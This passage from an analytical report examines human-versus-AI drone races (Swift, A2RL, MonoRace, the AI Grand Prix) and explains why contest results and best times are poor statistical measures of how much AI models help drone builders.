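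Swift's opponents were Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion; Thomas Bitmatta, two-time winner of the MultiGP International Open World Cup; and Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion. Each had a week to practise on the course. In each race, Swift and one human pilot started at a sound signal, and the first to complete three laps won. A drone could continue after a crash if it could still fly. If neither finished, the drone that had got further won.

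| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | 95% interval for Swift's win rate | Opponent's best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 (56%) | 27–81% | 17.956 s |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 (57%) | 25–84% | 18.746 s |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 (67%) | 35–88% | 21.160 s |
| All three | 25 | 15 (60%) | 41–77% | 17.956 s |

Swift's best time over three laps was 17.465 seconds, about half a second faster than Vanover's, or about 0.16 seconds per lap. The University of Zurich's *Challenge Accepted* mistakenly describes the half second as a lead over the best human lap. Part of the lead probably came from the start, because Swift took off an average of 0.12 seconds before the human pilots. *On Your Own* compares the best single laps in the published recordings and finds a gap of only 0.08 seconds, with 5.11 for Swift and 5.19 for the fastest human. It also finds that a human pilot reached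 the higher top speed, 21.5 metres per second against Swift's 19.4. Swift gained time mainly at the start and in tight turns, and in its fastest race it flew a shorter route than any of the humans did in theirs.

Of Swift's ten losses, four came from colliding with its opponent, four from hitting a gate, and only two from being slower. If all eight collisions ended Swift's flight, its completion rate was at most 17 out of 25, or 68 percent, not much better than the 60 percent that the Zurich team's AlphaPilot drone managed at its faster setting. Schaepper won three races without ever finishing in less than 21 seconds, so Swift must have crashed or flown far slower than usual in all three.

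The paper doesn't give the same breakdown for the human pilots' 15 losses. Some of Swift's wins may also have come from an opponent's crash, so the win rate alone doesn't measure how often Swift was faster.

The four collisions between drones are hard to blame on either side. Swift had no information about its opponent and flew as if it were alone, while a human pilot could see a drone ahead and keep away from it. Leaving these races out would raise Swift's record to 15 wins in 21, but avoiding other drones is part of racing, and some of the human pilots' losses may also have been due to collisions. Organisers who only want to measure how well a drone flies a course can avoid collisions by flying drones one at a time, as AlphaPilot did.

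Later work suggests that training can reduce such collisions. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports races between Schaepper and autonomous drones whose training took opponents into account. An autonomous drone made mid-air contact with Schaepper's drone once in the one-against-one races, and none did when Schaepper raced three at once. Unlike Swift, however, these drones relied on motion capture during the races.

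### How much 25 races can support

A win rate of 60 percent in 25 races is only an estimate of how often Swift would win if the races continued. A 95% confidence interval gives a range around such an estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 percent of repeated experiments. For a small number of races, a suitable formula is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

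where p is the observed win rate, n the number of races and z = 1.96. With p = 0.6 and n = 25, the interval runs from about 41 to 77 percent.

The range includes 50 percent, so the wins don't establish that Swift was better than its opponents at winning races. If Swift and the humans had been evenly matched, Swift would have had about a one in five chance of winning 15 or more of 25 races. If it had kept winning 60 percent of the time, it would have needed almost 100 races for the range to exclude 50 percent. The results against individual pilots are even weaker evidence. Swift won most of its races against each pilot, but one different result against Vanover or Bitmatta would have given that pilot the majority.

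The formula also treats the races as independent, like tosses of a coin, which they were not. The same three people flew them all, on one course, against one system. A pilot may have a bad day or learn during the week how to beat Swift, and either would affect several races. Statisticians can adjust for this with an effective number of races:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of races per pilot, about 8, and r measures how alike the results of one pilot's races are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If r were only 0.1, the 25 races would give as much information as about 14 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 35 to 80 percent. The value of r is unknown. Swift's win rates against the three pilots were similar, which gives no sign that r is large, but seven or nine races per pilot are too few to rule that out.

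This adjustment applies only to further races against the same people. Three pilots are a small sample for a claim about champions in general, and their speeds varied widely. Schaepper's best time was 3.2 seconds slower than Vanover's, more than six times Swift's lead over Vanover, so choosing different champions could easily have changed the result. Minchan Kim, another world champion, later flew a lap of 5.05 seconds on a close copy of the course, slightly faster than Swift's best, though with a more powerful drone.

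Bitmatta flew seven races and the other champions nine each, and Kaufmann and colleagues don't explain why. Nothing suggests that they stopped when the score looked good, but they could have ruled this out by fixing the number in advance and publishing it. Hackaday's *Human vs AI Drone Racing at the University of Zurich* (2022) gave a conflicting account, in which the visiting champions beat both a drone guided by tracking cameras and one that used its own camera. This report is second-hand and may describe other races during the visit, so it is weaker evidence than the published recordings. To avoid such uncertainty, organisers should list every race and state beforehand which ones will count.

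There is better evidence for Swift's speed than for its ability to win. Over the practice week and the races, the team collected 483 single laps by Swift and between 331 and 469 by each human pilot. Swift's median lap took 5.52 seconds, while the humans' medians ranged from 5.76 to 6.80 seconds. Swift's lap times also varied less. With hundreds of laps per pilot, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, Swift flew for the fastest expected time on every lap, while the human pilots chose each time whether to push for speed or fly safely. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the humans' caution rather than a lack of skill.

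### Fairness in both directions

The pilots and Swift flew drones with the same weight, shape and propulsion. The pilots' drones carried ballast in place of Swift's computer and tracking camera, much as the pilot's drone did in Fast Lightweight Autonomy. The drones could produce thrust of 4.1 times their weight, while Kaufmann and colleagues write that racing drones exert forces of five times their weight or more. The champions may therefore have flown less powerful drones than they were used to, although they had a week to adjust.

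Other differences were harder to remove.

| | Swift | Human pilots | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between seeing and acting | 40 milliseconds | 220 milliseconds on average | Swift |
| Sensing of motion | Inertial sensors on the drone | Video only | Swift |
| Camera images per second | 30 | 120 | Humans |
| Course preparation | Exact map, simulator, motion-capture data | One week of flying | Probably Swift |
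| After a crash | No training in recovery | Can continue if the drone still flies | Humans |
| Race tactics | Same approach whatever the opponent does | Can slow down when ahead | Humans |

At 20 metres per second, a drone travels 0.8 metres during Swift's reaction delay and 4.4 metres during a human pilot's. It travels 67 centimetres between images from Swift's camera and 17 centimetres between images from the human pilots' camera. Swift's faster reactions don't simply offset its lower image rate, because slow reactions and low image rates cause different mistakes. Swift's camera also had two lenses, whereas the human pilots saw video from a single camera.

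Whether Swift's quick reactions were unfair depends on what the race was meant to measure. A test of whether a machine can fly a course faster than a person should allow it every advantage it would have in real use, while a test of whether its software makes better decisions than a pilot needs to give both the same delay and sensors. Kaufmann and colleagues took a position between these two. They objected to earlier races in which the machine had motion capture and the human did not, but they accepted differences in sensors and reaction time when the equipment was on the drone.

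Both sides also knew the course in advance, but the champions had years of experience on other courses and could fly a new one straight away, if more slowly at first. Swift had practised only this course, in a simulator that the team had adjusted using flights through the same gates. Michigan Public reports that it worked only on the course it had trained for and in a specific environment. The team could retrain its software fairly quickly. According to Hackaday, the visiting pilots set up a new course and an AI system learned to fly it in less than two hours, but the article doesn't make clear whether this system used motion capture. To compare general racing skill, the organisers would have had to reveal a new course to both sides at the same time and limit their preparation.

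The Zurich team that built Swift also organised the test. They chose the hall, the drone, the opponents and the race rules, and their hall had the motion-capture system that Swift's training required. *MonoRace*, by the Delft team that won AlphaPilot and later the 2025 A2RL race, describes the A2RL race as the first "independently organized" human-against-AI drone race won by an AI. The Delft team has an obvious interest in this distinction, but it is a real one. An outside organiser might have chosen brighter lights or a course with fewer sharp turns, and Swift would probably have done worse. The Zurich team reduced the problem by asking an outside pilot to design the course and by publishing the race recordings, which allowed a rival group to recalculate the lap times. An AI developer that measures how much its own model helps drone builders would face the same doubts and could answer them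 in similar ways.

### The case for "champion-level"

Kaufmann and colleagues call Swift champion-level because it beat each champion, set the fastest time of the event, and used no outside help during the races. Their claim that Swift reached human champions' performance and at times exceeded it is fairly careful, and the evidence supports it. A drone far below champion level would be very unlikely to win 15 of 25 such races, since even the lower end of the simple interval for Swift's win rate is 41 percent. Showing that Swift was better than champions at winning races would require many more races and more pilots.

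Swift's developers also described limits to the result. They had not trained Swift to recover from a crash, while human pilots can hit something at full speed and carry on. Leonard Bauersfeld, one of the developers, told reporters that if a rival bumps the drone, it "has no idea how to handle this and crashes". The gate detector also depended on the hall looking as it had during training. The University of Zurich notes that Swift failed when there was too much light. The developers suggest training the detector and the error model in more varied conditions, but they didn't test this in the 25 races.

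In a commentary published with the paper, Guido de Croon, who helped build the drone that won AlphaPilot, added wind, less clearly defined gates and other racing drones to the conditions such a system would have to handle. These limits don't undermine the comparison with the human pilots, because they flew in the same hall and light. But a win in a familiar hall is weak evidence about how Swift would race outdoors.

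Other groups cannot easily settle these questions with Swift itself, because the Zurich team published an outline of its method but withheld the full source code to guard against misuse. Researchers can re-examine the 25 races, but they have to write their own version of the method to test it on another course.

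## What have races without tracking systems shown since 2025?

Swift raced on its own sensors, but its makers had used motion capture beforehand to measure the errors in those sensors and in the simulator. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) didn't allow such help at its first drone championship, in April 2025. It chose a hall with no tracking cameras and banned outside positioning at every stage, including practice and tuning. It held a second championship in January 2026. Later that year a new contest, Anduril's AI Grand Prix, also withheld the exact positions of the gates.

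### One camera and a map

At the April 2025 championship, every AI team flew the same drone, which the organisers had designed. It weighed 966 grams and carried one forward-facing camera, an inertial measurement unit and a small computer. Human pilots flew it too, according to a photo caption by TU Delft, whose drone laboratory, MAVLab, won the championship. The organisers also laid out the course. *MonoRace*, MAVLab's paper on its winning system, reports that teams could neither alter the course nor measure it precisely.

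Each lap had 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide and included a Split-S like the one on Swift's course. The clock ran from a drone's first pass through gate 1 to its second pass through gate 11, so time lost at take-off didn't count, though it may have in AlphaPilot.

The teams received track maps and training data in advance, according to *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page by MRS, a Czech robotics group that competed. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that MAVLab's drone flew without a preloaded map, but this is wrong, because the drone worked out its position from the known positions of the gates.

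MAVLab also used the gates to replace motion capture in tuning. From the drone's estimated position and the map, the software calculated which pixels of each image the gates should cover. A neural network marked the pixels that they did cover. The score for the match was

overlap = area covered by both ÷ area covered by either

and a perfect match would score 1. A search program then tried different values for the camera's angles and kept those with the highest average overlap over a whole flight.

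The camera sat on a flexible mount, and a crash or repair could shift it. An error of two degrees in the camera's angle moves the estimated position of a gate 10 metres away by about 35 centimetres. After a crash, the team flew the course with one of its safer controllers and ran the search on the recording. In one test on real race data, 40 tries of the search raised the overlap from 0.64 to 0.78 and brought the estimated camera angles to within about a degree of those from a standard calibration.

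The method needs square gates in known places, so it wouldn't work in a cave or a forest. But participants in an uplift trial could use it to tune a racing drone in an ordinary hall, which wasn't possible with Swift's method.

MAVLab closed the rest of the simulation-to-reality gap by training its controller on simulated drones whose properties varied at random, many of them by 40 or 50 percent. The controller is a small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that sends commands straight to the motors. A network that can fly all of these simulated drones has a good chance of flying the real one. On the team's fastest flight, the measured forces sometimes differed from the standard model's predictions by more than 30 percent, but the drone still finished.

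### A final without a finishing time

KAIST (2026), the South Korean university whose team came third, reports that the organisers selected 14 teams, eight of which reached the finals. The competition had four events. In the Grand Challenge, each team had the course to itself for 15 minutes, and only its fastest time counted. The best AI drones and the best human pilots then met in a knockout tournament. The other two events were a race between four AI drones and a race between pairs of AI drones along an 83-metre straight. MAVLab won every event except the four-drone race, which TII Racing won, according to UAS Vision's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World's Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race*.

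MAVLab's best time was 16.56 seconds for two laps. UAS Vision gives the course length as 170 metres, so the drone averaged roughly 20 metres per second, about three times the team's average in the AlphaPilot final. Its top speed was 28.2 metres per second.

The knockout results are harder to interpret.

| Round | MAVLab's time | Human opponent's time |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 s | Vicent: none |
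| Semi-final | 16.59 s | Killian Rousseau: none |
| Final | None | Yuki: none |

(The semi-final was also the 16.56-second flight. The organisers timed the drones by radio, while the team used the drone's own position estimate.)

None of MAVLab's three human opponents has a recorded finishing time, so MAVLab never beat a champion in a race that both are recorded as finishing. In at least six of the eight heats, one or both sides had no time, presumably because of a crash in most cases. KAIST and another AI team, Fly4Future, lost in the quarter-finals without finishing. At least four human flights also ended without a time, so the human pilots were taking risks too.

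How MAVLab won the final is unclear, since neither side has a time and no published account appears to settle the matter. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), whose researchers helped develop this type of controller, quotes team member Robin Ferede as saying that "our drone crossed the finish line first". If so, the radio timing may have missed it. If both drones crashed, the judges may have given the win to the one that got further, as in Swift's races.

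The evidence that MAVLab's drone was faster is much better than the evidence about how it won. Human pilots who finished in other heats took between 19.14 and 24.07 seconds, so both of MAVLab's recorded times beat all of theirs by about two seconds or more. Some of those pilots may have slowed down after an opponent crashed, but the 19.14-second time came from a close race that both pilots finished.

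MAVLab also changed its software between the three heats. It used one controller in the quarter-final and a faster one, retrained from the first, in the semi-final and final. Ferede told ESA that the team adjusted the network between runs. The three wins are therefore not three tests of the same system. An uplift trial would need to freeze each participant's software before the scored flights, or record every change.

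### What speed costs in reliability

*MonoRace* gives the number of flights for particular controllers, which earlier race reports mostly lack. The team trained several controllers during the competition and named each after its best time in whole seconds, so M16 was the fastest and M23 the slowest.

| Controller | Use | Flights finished | Completion rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M23 | The team's most reliable | 38 of 43 | 88% | 76–95% |
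| M17 | Won the time trial | 5 of 7 | 71% | 36–92% |

The paper describes a clear trade-off in which more aggressive controllers flew faster but less safely. Differences in training are a plausible reason. The team varied most of the simulated drone's properties by 50 percent for M23 and by 40 percent for M17, but varied some by only 15 or 20 percent for M16. A controller that has to handle very different drones must leave more room for error, which slows it down.

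The flight counts alone are weak evidence for the trade-off, though. Seven of the 50 flights in the table failed. If both controllers were equally reliable, two or more of those failures would fall among M17's flights by chance about one time in four. The team would have needed roughly 90 flights with each controller to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 88 and 71 percent.

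The causes of the crashes complicate the comparison further. Both of M17's failures came from an overloaded motion sensor, which upset the state estimation. Before the team corrected for this fault, M17 finished two flights out of four, and afterwards it finished three out of three. Most of M23's failures came from hardware or from software still under development. Faster flying probably did contribute to M17's crashes, because hard turns overload the sensor, but the team recovered at least some of the reliability by changing another part of the autonomy stack, without slowing the drone down. (Three successes in a row are still compatible with a true completion rate below 50 percent.)

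Whether M17 was a good choice depends on the race format. If it finishes 71 percent of its flights, it has a 98 percent chance of recording a time in at least one of three attempts, which is ideal for a time trial. But it has only a 36 percent chance of finishing three knockout heats with one attempt at each. M23 would have a 69 percent chance, but its time of about 23 seconds would lose to a human pilot on a good run. An uplift trial that scored only the best time would reward participants for choosing something like M17.

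The team also flew each controller 100 times in simulation. The simulated average completion times were close to the real times, but the simulated crash rates matched the real ones less well. Every controller finished about 90 percent of its simulated flights, and M16, the fastest, finished 94 percent, so the trade-off between speed and reliability hardly appeared. *MonoRace* explains that the simulator did not accurately model errors in the camera-based position estimates, and these errors caused some of the real crashes.

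This is only one team's experience with a handful of controllers on one course. But it suggests that an uplift trial could compare the speed of finished systems in a simulator, and would need real flights to measure how often they crash. Without those flights, an AI model that helped users write a fast controller and a fragile vision system could appear more useful than it was.

### Faulty cables, overloaded sensors and a collision

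The common platform caused some of the crashes. The drone's long camera cables bent under acceleration and touched other parts, such as the storage drive, whose electrical noise corrupted the images. In ten recorded flights, between 8 and 75 percent of the images were corrupted. Two of these flights crashed. In one, the camera failed completely. In the other, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next.

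MAVLab's software tolerated milder image corruption. The gate detector found nothing in the corrupted parts of an image, and later checks rejected gate corners that didn't fit the expected pattern or were too far from the predicted position. The drone then relied on its motion sensors until the next good image. It once finished both laps with half of its images corrupted.

The accelerometer was also a problem, because vibration pushed its readings past its limit of 16 times the acceleration of gravity (16 g), mostly in the Split-S. The controller's turns alone reached only about 7 g. Past the limit, the sensor gave erratic values instead of staying at 16 g, and the position estimate went wrong so quickly that the drone nearly always crashed. To correct this, the team's software compared each reading with the acceleration predicted by a mathematical model of the drone, and used the model's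 value when the two differed by more than 22 metres per second squared.

Drones built to the same design are not always equally good. *MonoRace* mentions that the quality of the motion sensors varied from drone to drone. In an uplift trial, a participant who received a drone with a bad cable could lose several flights for reasons unrelated to AI. Organisers would need to test each drone beforehand, assign the drones to participants at random and log the cause of every crash.

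MAVLab's system won the time trial but lost the four-drone race to slower drones because it could not detect other drones. Its drone took off first and flew more than twice as fast as the slowest of the others, so it soon had to overtake them. It flew into another team's drone and finished third.

### A faster lap and a lost match

The second championship took place in Abu Dhabi on 21 and 22 January 2026. DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* (2026) reports that all the AI drones again had the same minimal equipment. In the AI speed race, TII Racing recorded the fastest lap of the championship, 12.032 seconds, ahead of MAVLab's 12.832, according to City AM's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*. These lap times can't be compared directly with the winning time from April 2025, which covered two laps, so they don't show how much faster the drones had become.

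TII Racing's drone then met Minchan Kim, a human world champion, in a best-of-nine final, and Kim won. According to DroneDJ's headline, one mistake decided the match. A drone can set the fastest lap and still lose such a match, because the lap record is the best of many attempts, while any crash in the match can lose the drone a race.

A best-of-nine match ends when one side has won five races. If a side wins each race with probability p, and the races are independent, its chance of winning the match is

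P = Σ C(9, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k races out of nine. (The formula counts all nine races, but playing on after one side has five wins would not change the winner.) For p = 0.6, the chances of winning exactly 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 races are 25.1, 25.1, 16.1, 6.0 and 1.0 percent, which add up to about 73 percent. A side that wins 60 percent of its races in the long run therefore still loses such a match about 27 percent of the time.

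Kim's win is some evidence, though not strong, that the human was the stronger racer. Kim would be 2.75 times as likely to win the match if Kim, rather than the drone, had a 60 percent chance of winning each race. A side with that chance would need a match of about 65 races to win 95 percent of the time. Nine races are enough to detect larger differences, since a side with a 75 percent chance in each race would lose the match only about 5 percent of the time.

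The match therefore doesn't reverse the April 2025 result, which did not establish that AI drones reliably beat champions. After both championships, the best drones and pilots seem close enough that the outcome of a short race depends heavily on who crashes.

### Different methods on the same drone

The teams' software differed widely. KAIST's team of four graduate students used visual-inertial odometry, corrected with the known gate positions, and a conventional controller that repeatedly calculates the best path over the next few moments. It came third in April 2025, so a team could place high without reinforcement learning. The result doesn't show how much either control method contributed to performance, because the teams also differed in experience, staff and time.

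*On Your Own* describes another system that its developers didn't tune with tracking data. They tested it in a hall with motion capture, where they could check its position estimates, and in one without. The version published in a robotics journal in 2026 reports that the system matched professional pilots in both halls. In the second hall, nobody knew the drone's true position, so the developers could judge the system only by lap times and crashes.

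Getting the software to work on a real drone was often the hard part. Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition* describes a University of Illinois team's preparation for the second championship. The team passed an early stage easily, then had to build a practice drone from nearly 50 components, some of which arrived late because of tariffs and shipping problems. In Abu Dhabi in October 2025, the team transferred its software to the organisers' drone. Manual flights went well, but the delays in the sensor data varied more than the software could handle.

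If an image reaches the software 17 milliseconds late, a drone flying at 20 metres per second has already moved 34 centimetres. MAVLab's software recorded when each image was taken, corrected the position estimate for that moment, and then used later motion readings to bring the estimate up to date. In a simulation of the race, this reduced the typical position error from 29 to 10 centimetres.

An AI model might well have helped the Illinois team write similar code if someone had first recognised that delays were the problem, but it could have done little about the late components. An uplift trial that supplied working drones would therefore probably show a larger effect of AI than one in which participants had to obtain their own.

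Teams also had to practise on site. TU Wien, whose student team entered the second championship, describes two qualifying rounds and a five-week training phase in October and November 2025. A trial with hundreds of participants could hardly give each one that much time with a real drone.

Newcomers can now start from a championship-winning system. TU Delft's list of publications includes the data and code for MonoRace, released in 2026, whereas the Zurich team withheld Swift's full source code. In an uplift trial, participants without an AI model could download MonoRace, which might shrink the measured uplift. The organisers would have to decide whether to allow this and apply the same rule to both groups.

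### The AI Grand Prix

Anduril, a US defence technology company, announced the AI Grand Prix in January 2026 together with the Drone Champions League, which had also co-organised the April 2025 race. The drones fly without human pilots. The prize pool is $500,000, and the winners may also receive a job offer from Anduril. Under the AI Grand Prix's *Official Rules*, people can enter alone or in teams of up to eight. Entrants first race in a simulator. The best then fly real drones in a qualifier, and the best of those advance to a final in Ohio. Every team uses the same drone, made by the US company Neros, and may not modify its hardware.

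About 3,000 teams entered the competition. *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition* (Troha, 2026) describes a Georgia Tech team that formed in June and at first worked mostly at weekends. The team chose conventional control over reinforcement learning because its members thought conventional control would transfer more safely to a real drone. Its software flew a lap in about 17 seconds in the second simulator round. The team came seventh in the virtual qualifiers, when it had not yet tested its software on a real drone.

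The physical qualifier took place in California in September 2026. Fifteen teams took part, according to Brejlová's article *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* on the Czech news site Lupa. Nobody knew in advance exactly where the gates would be, so the task differed from A2RL's, where a system like MonoRace uses the gates' known positions to work out where it is. Here the drone had to find each gate with its single camera before flying through it.

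Each team had four drones and was eliminated if it wrecked them all. Teams could repair damaged drones with spare parts but could not build new ones. If a team's software destroys a drone on 30 percent of its flights, four drones last about 13 flights on average, including practice flights. A time trial that counts only the best result does not penalize crashes this way.

Teams responded to these rules in opposite ways. A team from Kazakhstan launched its drone at full speed, and it crashed into the frame of the first gate. The Czech team Remānguys had its drone look for one gate, fly carefully through it and only then look for the next. The team lost two of its four drones and came ninth, but still reached the final because ten of the 15 teams qualified.

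The placings therefore reflect strategy as well as software quality, since a team that only wanted to reach the final had little reason to show how fast its drone could fly. If the organisers published every team's results from both stages, researchers could see how well simulator rankings predicted real flight for the same teams using a standard drone. The answer would still be rough, because the fifteen teams came from the top of a field of 3,000 and their simulator scores were probably close together. Sponsored teams could also enter the physical qualifier automatically.

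No report of the final had appeared by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the race has taken place. In January, DroneLife (2026) reported that the final was planned for November in Columbus, Ohio. After the California qualifier, Brejlová wrote that the final was less than a month away.

The AI Grand Prix's rules allow participants to develop their software with generative AI tools if they disclose this to the organisers in writing and guarantee that using the tools breaks no one else's licence terms. The competition could therefore have an unusually large record of which drone builders used AI, although the rules don't require teams to state how much of the work it did. Researchers would probably need the teams' consent to study these disclosures, because the organisers promise to use entries only for the competition.

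## Why is a winning time not a measure of uplift?

Uplift is the difference in performance between comparable groups of builders with and without AI tools, so a contest result can supply at most one of the two numbers needed. Even if the organisers of the AI Grand Prix published which teams had used AI tools, and those teams had the fastest drones, this would not show that the tools made the drones faster. Each team decided for itself whether to use them, and the teams that did may also have had more money or practice. A winning time alone is weaker evidence still, because it describes one drone from one team.

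### The missing comparison group

None of the programs and races described so far divided its teams into a group with some aid and a similar group without it. Their organisers had no reason to. *Competitions for Benchmarking* (Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2015) explains that an experiment evaluates a specific hypothesis, while a competition usually evaluates the general abilities of robots. That an AI model helps people build drones is a specific hypothesis, and testing it requires a comparison group that builds drones without the model.

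Racing a drone against human pilots does not measure uplift, because the race compares how well the drone and the pilots fly, while uplift is how much an AI model helps a team build the drone. If a team with an AI model builds a drone that beats a champion pilot by two seconds, and an equally good team without the model does the same, the uplift is zero.

Behnke (2006) argues in *Robot Competitions* that contests are ideal benchmarks for robotics, but concedes that they evaluate entire systems, so it is often unclear which component caused a difference in performance. An AI model's effect is even harder to isolate, because the model may have helped with any component or with none that affected the result.

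Researchers could compare contestants who used AI with those who did not, but differences in experience could distort the result. Suppose 50 new teams and 50 experienced teams enter, and AI has no effect on whether a team finishes the course. With or without it, 20 percent of the new teams and 60 percent of the experienced teams finish. The new teams are keener on AI, so 40 of them use it, compared with only 10 of the experienced teams. As a result, 28 percent of the teams using AI finish, compared with 52 percent of the others.

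| | New teams that finish | Experienced teams that finish | All teams that finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 8 of 40 | 6 of 10 | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| Without AI | 2 of 10 | 24 of 40 | 26 of 50 (52%) |

AI appears to lower the finishing rate by 24 percentage points. If the experienced teams had been the ones keen to use AI, it would have appeared to raise the rate by the same amount. Researchers who know which teams are new can compare new teams with each other and experienced teams with each other, but they cannot do this for differences that nobody recorded, such as patience or free time. Randomly choosing which teams get the AI model deals with both recorded and unrecorded differences.

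### Who enters a contest

Contest entrants also differ from most of the people an uplift assessment might cover. KAIST's team came third in the April 2025 race and won $112,250, and KAIST calls the professor behind it the "Godfather of Autonomous Drone Racing". *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (2024) reports that large prizes and financial support for selected teams make top laboratories and leading companies much more interested in taking part. Organisers then narrow the field, as AlphaPilot's did when they chose nine of 424 teams.

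Results from experts could understate or overstate how much an AI model would help a novice. A model may add little to the work of a laboratory that has written gate detectors for ten years, but help a student who has never written one a great deal. But experts are also better at spotting bad advice. The models' wrong answers explained some of the novices' failures in the 2025 biology trial, and a specialist might have caught several of those errors.

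Even if the organisers assigned AI to teams at random, comparing only the finalists would distort the result. Suppose each group has four teams, which would score 50, 60, 70 and 80 points without AI, and AI adds 10 points to every score. Teams need 70 points to reach the final. Without AI, two teams qualify, with an average of 75. With AI, the scores are 60, 70, 80 and 90, so three teams qualify, with an average of 80. The difference among the finalists is 5 points, half the true uplift, because AI has helped a weaker team into the final. An assessment therefore has to count every team it assigned, including those that dropped out early.

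### The fastest of many flights

Two comparable groups would still give a misleading answer if the organisers scored them as many races do, by the fastest flight. Suppose two teams have equally good drones. Both average 20 seconds over the course, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and their times follow a bell curve. One team finishes five flights and the other 20. The expected best time is

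expected best time = average − standard deviation × e(n)

where e(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n flights lies from the average, on average. A table from the University of Washington gives 1.163 for five flights and 1.867 for 20. The expected best times are therefore

20 − 2 × 1.163 = 17.7 seconds for the team with five flights

20 − 2 × 1.867 = 16.3 seconds for the team with 20 flights

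The 1.4-second gap comes entirely from the number of flights. The team with 20 flights will have the better time in four contests out of five, because each of the 25 flights is equally likely to be the fastest.

A time trial like the one in April 2025, in which each team had 15 minutes, could easily produce such a gap. A team that launches every three minutes gets five flights, and a team that launches every 45 seconds gets 20. An AI model that helped a team fix its code faster between flights could therefore improve the team's best time by allowing more flights, without improving how the drone flies. Saving time also helps the team, and a trial might well want to measure it, but the best time alone can't distinguish it from an improvement in the drone's flying.

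Giving both teams the same number of flights removes this bias, but scoring them on their best times still favours the less consistent team, as the best-run rule did in the Subterranean Challenge's Circuits. If both teams finish ten flights and average 20 seconds, a team with a standard deviation of 3 seconds can expect a best time of 15.4 seconds, and a team with a standard deviation of 2 seconds can expect 16.9.

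Luck can also inflate the top score when AI researchers rank models. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it added 0.9 percentage points to the top score of 79.2 percent on a leaderboard of 173 models tested on 500 programming tasks. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. Developers can increase the effect by entering more often. In a simulation of another leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a developer who privately tested 20 versions of a model and published only the best could expect about 50 extra points. A weaker family of models could then outrank a stronger one that had a single entry.

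Even when systems get the same number of attempts, their order can depend on whether they are ranked by best or average score. *ExplorationBench* (2026) gave each AI system three attempts to work out the hidden rules of an invented programming language. Claude Opus 5 had the highest best score, at 89.0 percent against 88.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the higher average, at 79.5 percent against 73.5, and its worst attempt scored 73.8 percent against 49.0 for Claude Opus 5. *ExplorationBench* ranks systems by their best attempt but also reports their average and worst scores.

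*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) paraphrases the usual report of a best result as "There once existed an instance of our model that once achieved a result X". In response to the defence that users can also try several times and keep the best, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) points out that the method under test is then "try N times and keep the best", and that a single maximum is only one trial of this method. The defence is weaker still for drones, because a team can reuse the best of several controllers but cannot repeat the luck that made one flight fast.

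Even organisers who know the limits of a single result sometimes count only a team's best run. Amigoni and colleagues, who designed the RoCKIn contests for household and factory robots to come close to scientific experiments, write that a single result is not enough to establish success. Yet in the first contest, in 2014, each team could attempt a household task up to five times, and the organisers used only its best score to decide the winner.

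### A flight that has to succeed

Counting only the fastest flight also hides failures. In a time trial, a controller that needs 17 seconds and finishes half its flights beats one that needs 23 seconds and finishes 88 percent, as long as the faster one finishes at least once. These figures are close to the early record of M17 and the full record of M23 in *MonoRace*.

| Attempts for each controller | Fast controller wins | Slow controller wins |
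|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 44% |
| 3 | 88% | 12% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The fast controller is more likely to win the race even when each controller has a single attempt, because it wins whenever it finishes and a crash has no penalty beyond losing the race. For a single flight through a damaged building, the slow controller would be the better choice, with an 88 percent chance of success compared with 50 percent for the fast one. For every ten flights completed, the fast controller also fails about ten times and the slow one between one and two times.

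If people without an AI model built the slow controller and people with the model built the fast one, a trial could accurately report either that AI made drones 6 seconds faster or that it lowered the completion rate by 38 percentage points. The organisers would have to decide beforehand which outcome mattered. Otherwise, they could choose whichever made the model look better.

Comparing average finishing times can also mislead, because the averages leave out drones that did not finish, and AI can change which drones finish. Suppose ten people build drones without AI, and four of the drones finish in 20 seconds each. Ten similar people build drones with AI. Four of their drones finish in 18 seconds each, and another four, which would not have finished without AI, take 30 seconds each. The average finishing time is 20 seconds without AI and 24 seconds with it. AI appears to slow drones down,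 even though it made four of them faster and enabled four more to finish.

The average speeds from Fast Lightweight Autonomy carry this risk, since Norton and Yanco left out flights that missed the goal, which were 41 to 84 percent of attempts, depending on the experiment. Amigoni and colleagues used a safer rule. They ranked robots by how many parts of the task they completed, then by the number of errors, and used time only to break ties. Under this rule, the group with AI would rank higher in the example, because it had eight finishers and the other group had four.

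### Better drones, shared code and prizes

Comparing winning times from before and after an AI model appeared would not work either, because other things improve between contests. MAVLab's drone averaged about 7 metres per second in the AlphaPilot final of 2019 and about 20 in April 2025. Part of the difference is the drone. AlphaPilot's could lift only 1.4 times its weight, while *MonoRace* reports thrust of up to seven times the drone's weight in 2025. A drone that holds its height can accelerate sideways by at most

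g × √(r² − 1)

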